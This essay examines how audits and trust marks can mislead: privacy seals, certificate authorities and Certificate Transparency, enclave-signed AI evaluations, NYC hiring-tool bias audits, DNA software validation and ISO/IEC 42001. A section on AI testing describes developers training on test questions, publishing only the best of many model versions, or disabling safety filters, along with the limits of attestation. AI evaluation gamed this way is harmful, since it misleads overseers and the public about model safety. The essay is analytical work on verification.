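To judge which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings with the seal sellers' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites.

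| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe would have had to reject about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it certified just for sites with the seal to be as trustworthy as those without it.

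One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and those with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy. The result also held after adjusting for a site's popularity and type.

The measure of trustworthiness is easier to dispute. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses, and SiteAdvisor penalised behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed. For example, TRUSTe had no rule against the volume of email from Maxmoolah.com, a member that offered "free" gifts and sent 485 messages a week to a tester who gave it an email address. TRUSTe replied to Edelman that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, though it conceded that it would itself err the other way.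 It also pointed out that Maxmoolah and another of Edelman's examples had left the programme.

TRUSTe's privacy seal was hollow for visitors worried about spam, in the sense that its test had little to do with that risk. TRUSTe has a point that the seal isn't a spam rating, but few visitors will have read the programme rules, and someone about to type in an email address probably cares a good deal about spam.

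TRUSTe's enforcement was also weak by its own figures. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. After users complained about Gratis Internet, TRUSTe investigated and cleared the company in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

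Edelman also traced TRUSTe's membership back through archived web pages. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This fits a story in which well-known companies gave the seal a good name and worse ones later paid to share it. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because Edelman had no old ratings and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did in 2006. (The 3.4% covers all 1,554 members. The 5.4% in the table seems to be higher because it covers only popular sites.)

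### The stricter seal stayed small

The BBBOnline seal came from the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about companies. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of BBBOnline's 287 sites were untrustworthy, but a random group of 287 uncertified sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. BBBOnline therefore fairly clearly avoided TRUSTe's problem, but the data don't clearly establish that sites with its seal were better than average.

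BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its careful checks took time, and sites that wanted a seal sooner could apply to TRUSTe instead. BBBOnline's other seal, for general reliability, had about 50,000 members, each checked less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

If visitors had learned how little TRUSTe's seal was worth, they would have ignored it and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly and others never do, which is enough to keep a worthless seal profitable. Delve's trust pages, which showed every control ticked at the first login, would have appealed to similarly uninformed readers.

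In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also accused TRUSTe of letting members keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order in March 2015. The settlement came to less than $200 per skipped review, while a member might pay TRUSTe forty times that in a single year. The order was a stronger deterrent because TRUSTe could owe up to $16,000 for each later violation.

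The skipped reviews cannot explain Edelman's result, because the membership data date from January 2006, before the period in which TRUSTe allegedly stopped rechecking sites. TRUSTe was apparently already accepting bad sites by then.

### Certificate authorities and their auditors

When a browser connects to a bank, it must verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. A company called a certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, such as google.com, and signs a certificate tying that name to a key. Browsers come with a list of authorities and accept certificates from any of them. With few exceptions, any authority can sign a certificate for any domain, so one hacked or careless authority endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

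Certificate authorities also choose and pay their own auditors, who mostly work to an accountants' standard called WebTrust or to European equivalents. But although ordinary users never see the audit reports, browser makers do. If they remove an authority from their trusted lists, it has almost nothing left to sell.

Web browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 after a break-in. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report from the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs what happened. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1 and made the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem.

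DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Someone used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. The certificate became public on August 28, after a user there got a warning from Chrome. The warning appeared because Google had built into Chrome a short list of the authorities that could issue certificates for its sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

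The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers, and someone had tampered with the logs DigiNotar kept on them, so investigators could not treat a clean log as evidence that a server had issued no false certificates. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

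DigiNotar had passed an audit, but PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) issued the report two and a half years before the breach and warned that controls can miss fraud and that its conclusions might not hold in later periods. The report is therefore weak evidence that the auditor was careless. Fox-IT's team found a firewall with many exceptions between supposedly separate parts of the network. An auditor could have tested this firewall, but the exceptions may have been added after the audit.

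### Symantec, WoSign and a rejected auditor

In September 2015, Google discovered that staff at Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission as an internal test. Symantec first counted 23 improper test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching public records, and the total eventually passed 2,600, mostly for domains that nobody had registered.

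In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla mailing list flagged another batch of questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about their security problems. Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates altogether, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert.

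Removing an authority as large as Symantec overnight would have broken many websites. Google announced the full timetable in September 2017 and finished the removal only with Chrome 70, around October 2018. It dealt with the older certificates first. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that those issued before June 2016 were the most at risk. DigiNotar had been removed within days, so a large authority is clearly treated more patiently than a small one, though its customers also need more time to switch.

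In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signature method. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

In the model from Gujarat, this raises the penalty D without any fine, because an auditor whose reports no browser maker will accept loses every client in this line of work at once. The threat works partly because only a few organisations have to agree on it. SOC 2 reports, by contrast, go to thousands of purchasing managers, and no single one matters much to an auditor.

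### How Certificate Transparency works

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up certificates. The logs are append-only, meaning that operators can add entries but cannot remove or change any without leaving evidence. A certificate normally goes through these steps:

1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate and sends it to several logs.
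2. Each log sends back a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate soon, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, and the website installs it.
4. A visitor's browser looks for enough timestamps from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it blocks the connection with a warning.
5. The domain's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that the owner never requested.

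Chrome began requiring timestamps for all new certificates at the end of April 2018. Apple followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. An authority can no longer hide a false certificate and still have it work in these browsers.

The logs depend on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, here 32 bytes long, and changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different hash. The log's software hashes every certificate, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left, called the root. The operator regularly signs and publishes the root.

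Suppose a log has eight certificates, A to H, and someone wants to check that it contains C. The log supplies three hashes: one for D, one for the pair A–B and one for the group E–H. The checker hashes C, combines it with D's hash, then with the one for A–B and finally with the one for E–H. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash, and 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. A log of a billion certificates therefore needs only 30 hashes, or

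30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added certificates to the log since an earlier date. If the log held A to D yesterday and holds A to H today, the operator supplies the hash for E to H, and the checker combines it with yesterday's root. The result should match today's root. If the operator had changed or deleted C overnight, it would not match.

A dishonest operator could still keep two complete logs and show one only to the victim. Each log would pass its own proofs, so people have to compare the roots they receive to detect the deception. Browsers don't normally request an inclusion proof on each visit, partly because the request would tell the log's operator which site the person is visiting. They mostly accept the signed timestamps instead, and browser makers require timestamps from more than one log so that one dishonest operator can't deceive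 a browser alone.

### What a log leaves out

The logs helped expose both of Symantec's failures. Google used them in 2015 to find the test certificates that Symantec had missed, and a researcher found the 2017 batch in them.

But a log records only that an authority issued a certificate. It does not show whether the person who requested the certificate controlled the domain, whether the authority's servers are secure, or whether the website's operator is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a genuine certificate for it.

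Somebody also has to check the public logs of certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until a post on a mailing list in September 2025. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, although Chrome and Firefox did not.

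Even so, SOC 2 has no comparable log. If auditors had been required to publish the test results from their reports in one, anyone could have run DeepDelver's text search without a leak. Companies would object that the reports describe their defences, so a practical version might publish only the parts the auditor writes.

### Signed records of AI tests

An AI developer that publishes a good safety score asks readers to trust that it ran the stated test on the model it sells, and that it did not train the model on the questions. Several research groups want to replace some of this trust with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The computer's chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running. Engineers call the signed record a "remote attestation", though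 it contains no examiner's opinion.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working example of an audit run inside an enclave. The auditor and the developer first check the hash of the enclave's software. The auditor then sends in the encrypted test, and the developer sends in the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the record goes into a public log. Later users can get signed evidence that their answers came from the model that received that score.

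The prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models. Schnabl and colleagues report that running it cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches their test on an ordinary processor without an enclave.

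The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Newer hardware has largely solved the overhead problem. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an enclave that includes a GPU and measured less than 11% extra running time for common operations. Their system can also sign records of how a developer trained a model and on what data.

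### Google's double-blind test

In 2026 Google tried a double-blind test on its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An outside tester usually has to send its questions to the developer, who might train on them, or ask for a copy of the model, which developers almost never provide. In a double-blind test, the questions and the model both go into an enclave, and neither side sees what the other has put in. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the benchmark maker MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own set of questions. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

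Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this claim. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the testers could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild one layer of the software exactly to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the record.

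This matters because, as Trask and colleagues explain, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. AVERI knew about the unreadable code and accepted the arrangement, and there is no sign that Google looked at anything. But the testers still had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety.

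Physical attacks are another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server uses equipment costing under $1,000 to steal the keys that sign enclave records. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, which is a serious gap in an audit because the company being audited may own the server.

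A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *Sable* (2026) describes a system in which the server attaches a proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. Such proofs have been slow to produce. An earlier system needed up to fifteen minutes for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

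The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### A true record of the wrong test

An enclave can prove that a certain test ran on a certain model and produced a certain score, but not that the test was the right one. If the questions are too easy, the chip still signs a high score, and experts disagree about how well existing AI tests measure danger.

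The same problem affects safety filters. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes that an AI service attach a signed record to each reply, showing that a named, publicly available filter handled it. A customer could then catch a company that had switched its filter off to save money. But a filter that misses half of all dangerous requests would get the same valid signature as one that misses none.

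Trask and colleagues hope that checking an AI evaluation will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock that browsers show beside a secure web address. The comparison is slightly worrying because many people thought the padlock meant that a site was trustworthy, when it only meant that the connection was encrypted. Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in 2023 for this reason.

A developer can also choose among true records. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

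1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88,

and the enclave would sign that pass quite truthfully. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. A public log would help if the enclave had to record the start of every test before anyone saw the score. An auditor could then ask what had happened in the other 19.

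## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

AI developers can usually choose which test results to publish, but New York City's Local Law 144 takes away part of that choice for employers who screen job applicants with software. An independent auditor must check the software every year for differences between the sexes and between racial groups, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024).

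### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment about whom to hire or promote. The employer must have a bias audit of the software that is at most a year old, and must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

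The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, which define "substantially assist" narrowly. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25% needs an audit. An employer that uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 35% does not, even though the score could still decide who gets the job. Outsiders can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

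Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The final rules also widened the range of statistical methods that count, so industry didn't get everything it wanted.

### The impact ratio, and how pooling can hide a bad one

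The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two.

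US regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look, but not as proof.

The auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this example, two employers have opposite problems.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
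| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 0.33 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | 0.97 |

At employer A the tool selects women half as often as men, and at employer B it selects men a third as often as women. Pooling the data from both employers gives a ratio of 0.97, which makes the selection rates for men and women look nearly equal.

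Employer A can publish the 0.97 as long as it gave the auditor its own data, even if it has years of records that would support a separate audit. The rules require it to explain where the data came from, but not to publish its own ratio. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. Auditors may also use artificial "test data" if there is too little real data for a statistically significant result.

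For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, nine men and one woman, the same ratio for interviews is 0.11. The audit's figure of 1.00 is accurate, but it is based on a cutoff that the employer doesn't use.

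The law also sets no passing score. The city's rules include an example audit of a made-up "culture fit" tool, in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain some of the low ratio. An employer that published this result would comply with Local Law 144 and could keep using the tool, although it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

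### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
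| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of those employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

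The sample also leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice emailed afterwards.

The audits the students did find were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

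An employer with a low ratio has a reason to hide it, because publishing it could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year. If the city has a 1% chance of noticing, the expected fine is less than $5,500, which is probably less than a single discrimination suit would cost. The missing audits may therefore include many of those with the lowest ratios, though the researchers could not prove this from public documents.

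### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the earlier finding of nine in 386, but much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial groups and fourteen combinations). If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be

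1 − 0.977^23 ≈ 0.41.

Low ratios were common enough that many employers could have published one, and some did, which suggests that employers did not hide every bad result.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If those 100 were all women and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 45 / 200 = 22.5% and the ratio 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28%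 of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Only 16% of reports used test data, but some of that data had nothing to do with any applicant. One auditor generated scores with a random-number function, which tends to give every group about the same result however biased the tool is. Another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. This closely resembles the Delve allegation about results that did not depend on the client, except that these auditors disclosed what they had done.

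Audits that several employers posted for tools from HireVue, a hiring software firm, also had many numbers in common. The most likely explanation is that the audits pooled data from multiple employers, which is lawful, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

### When an audit makes a tool look better than it is

Researchers call an audit that gives false assurance about an inadequate system "audit washing". New York's audits make this easy because a vendor can truthfully describe any audited tool as "independently audited for bias", whatever its ratios. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority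 of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

The audits also show checklist drift. The rules allow auditors to test for more than the law requires, but nearly every audit covers only the required sexes and racial groups. Age and disability are absent, even though an employer can be sued for discriminating on either basis. Most of the 2024 audits that followed one from 2023 used the same auditor and the same type of data, and some appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. An employer can technically renew its audit by reposting last year's numbers with a new date, without learning anything about how the tool behaves now.

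Software can also do the required calculations. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe one such tool from the audit firm Eticas and warn of problems with the reliability of the data and the choice of groups to test. Dividing one rate by another needs no judgment, so automating it makes sense. But automation makes it even easier to skip the harder question of whether the data describe the employer's actual hiring.

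The auditors are only partly to blame. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from both. The law imposes duties only on employers, so a vendor can refuse to help an auditor without breaking it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

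Almost anyone can be an auditor. The rules require no licence or training, though they exclude people who helped build or sell the tool and people who work for, or have a financial stake in, the employer or vendor. The company can still choose and pay its auditor, which creates the same incentives as in Gujarat. During the rulemaking, a member of the public warned on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that companies would have to rely on an unregulated auditing industry. Groves and colleagues later found that practitioners disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

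### The city found one problem, the state found 17

The department relies mainly on complaints, but job seekers can hardly complain if they don't know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how complaints were handled and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one.

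The 17 are only potential violations. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing about its use of AI. The department therefore faces the problem of null compliance too, but as a regulator it can at least ask the employer how it weighs the score.

The city promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, itself one of the busiest bias auditors. Since then the department has gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement, though it is describing the department's work in general. The City Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of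 how such tools affect employees. None of these steps is a penalty under Local Law 144, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025.

Better enforcement would fix only some of the faults, as would better auditors.

| Fault | Would stricter enforcement fix it? | Could the auditor fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A covered employer posts no audit | Yes | No |
| An employer gives the score slightly less weight than the interview | No, the rules exempt it | No |
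| A pooled ratio hides one employer's result | No, the rules allow pooling | Yes, by reporting each employer separately |
| An auditor uses random data | Only if enough real data existed | Yes, by refusing to |
| Most applicants' race or sex is unknown | No | Partly, by showing how far the ratio could move |
| A tool with a ratio of 0.33 stays in use | No, there is no passing score | No |

The wording of the rules therefore seems to have done the most damage. Even a diligent department could not have made employer A publish its ratio of 0.50. Weak enforcement probably matters most for employers that knew they needed an audit and either hid the audit or never got one, but nobody knows how many there are.

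### What the law achieved

Before the law, job seekers had almost no public figures on how these tools treat different groups. By late 2024 they had 116 audits, however flawed, and researchers could see for the first time what commercial bias auditors do. The law also created paid work for at least 11 audit firms. Still, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body behind the interview study, judges that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing system that made hiring fairer.

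Compliance is also fairly cheap by design. Employers can share an audit, and the calculations need only a table of applicants and results. Cost matters because large employers can hardly handle hiring without software. In a comment on the draft rules, the hospital system NYU Langone reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, nearly 29 per position, and objected even to the ten-day notice. A tougher audit, with separate data for each employer and checks on the vendor's model, would cost more and might deter small employers from using such tools.

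Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that employers were giving up automated hiring tools even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in the city. This might protect applicants from a biased tool or expose them to a biased recruiter. Another commenter on the draft rules pointed out that a person who skims a CV for ten seconds leaves no record that anyone could audit. Nobody has shown whether the law has made hiring in New York fairer or less fair.

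Having no passing score has an advantage, because employers would have much more reason to shop for a lenient auditor or choose flattering data if a low ratio banned a tool. The law lost most of this advantage because a low ratio can still be used in a lawsuit. A passing score would make more sense alongside independent checks of the auditor's data.

### DNA software that met its standard

Crime laboratories have a similar problem, although their standard requires much more than a table of ratios. Probabilistic genotyping software interprets samples that contain DNA from several people. It estimates how much more likely the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

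A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 describes how. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated these tests as audits and compared five public reports on STRmix, more than 280 pages in all, with the standard's requirements and its broader aims. They concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of those aims.

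| What the standard was meant to achieve | What the reports did |
|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Two of the five gave the software the true number of people in the sample, which an analyst has to estimate |
| Use samples like those in the laboratory's real cases | None stated which range of samples the laboratory intended to analyse |
| Decide in advance what counts as good enough | They used words such as "high", "close" and "as expected" |
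| Set limits on when to use the software | None ruled out any type of sample because of errors in the tests |

The software's results depend heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed DNA to a sample. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated that number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of these errors led the software to miss people whose DNA was present. A laboratory that enters the true number during testing avoids these errors in its tests, but they can still occur in its casework.

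The Maryland State Police found that the software wrongly pointed away from true contributors in up to 16% of tests and wrongly pointed toward other people in up to 1.3%. They reported that the software had performed "as expected". Those rates may be acceptable for some kinds of sample, but because nobody had written down a limit beforehand, it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure. One New York City report described false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". In a later report, the same laboratory relied on trained analysts to recognise such errors but did not test whether they could.

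Jin and colleagues attribute most of this to the standard's wording. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and they can do both in a paragraph. Because the standard lists the software's accuracy and the analyst's choices as separate requirements, a laboratory can test each without testing them together. The standard mentions finding the software's "limitations" but doesn't require anyone to record them.

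These gaps could affect trials. Judges in two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. That objection is harder to raise if a laboratory never sets a range. In another case, *Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards, including ASB's, in favour of admitting the evidence.

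The study has clear limits. Jin and colleagues read each requirement as generously as possible to find out what the standard permits, and an official assessor might be stricter. Five reports are a small share of the hundred or so that probably exist, and laboratories chose to publish them. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve such software. The researchers also judged only the audits, and STRmix itself may work well on most samples. Still, only one of the five reports claims to follow ASB 018, and three date from before it was published. If the generous reading is right, those three laboratories could have met the new standard without running any new tests.

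## ISO/IEC 42001 and other certificates for AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which a company governs the AI it builds or uses. It requires the company to decide which AI risks are acceptable, whereas crime laboratories could meet their DNA software standard without writing down beforehand how many errors they would accept. However, the company sets the limits itself. As with ISO 27001, the company hires a certification body to audit its management system and issue a certificate.

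### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Most of the standard's requirements oblige a company to make a decision, write it down and act on it.

| Requirement | What the company decides | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which products and activities the system covers | Whether the written scope matches the work |
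| Risk assessment | Which risks are acceptable | Whether staff apply the company's criteria consistently |
| Impact assessment | How to judge harm to people and society | Whether it considered foreseeable misuse |
| Statement of applicability | Which of 38 listed controls it needs | Whether it justified each exclusion |
| Internal audit | How often, and who does it | Whether the auditors were impartial and managers got the results |
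| Management review | How often | Whether managers considered past failures and decided on improvements |

The 38 controls include keeping logs while an AI system is in use, recording where its data came from, and giving staff a way to report concerns. A company can also add its own.

The impact assessment is probably the most useful requirement that ISO/IEC 42001 adds to those of ISO 27001. A company has to consider what its AI could do to individuals and society, not only to its own information. But the company decides which outsiders, if any, can read the result.

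ISO/IEC 42001's control on testing requires a developer to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system. Suppose two developers each send their chatbot 1,000 requests for help with making a chemical weapon. One will release the chatbot only if it helps at most once, while the other will accept up to 200 helpful answers. Both could be certified if they write their limit down, run the test, record the result and get their managers to approve the remaining risk.

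An auditor would have to object if the second chatbot helped 250 times and the developer ignored its own limit. A good auditor might also ask how a limit of 200 fits the developer's impact assessment or the law. But the standard sets no numerical limit that the auditor could cite. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

It is reasonable for a standard this general to leave the limits to someone else. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and most of them have nothing to do with weapons. The certification body Schellman gives the example of StackAware, a company that turns speech into text with OpenAI's software. StackAware's assessments raised political bias and copyright, among other things, and a limit on chemical weapons advice would be useless to it. For a frontier developer, though, the limits are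 what outsiders most want to know, and the certificate doesn't contain them.

In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the text of ISO (2023) without changes. National standards bodies in its member countries must now publish it, but the adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

### Who may certify an AI company

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for certification bodies, the firms that audit against ISO 42001. A certification body may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may not outsource certification work to another firm, but it may use individual outside auditors.

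Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand the client's kind of AI, including techniques such as machine learning, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

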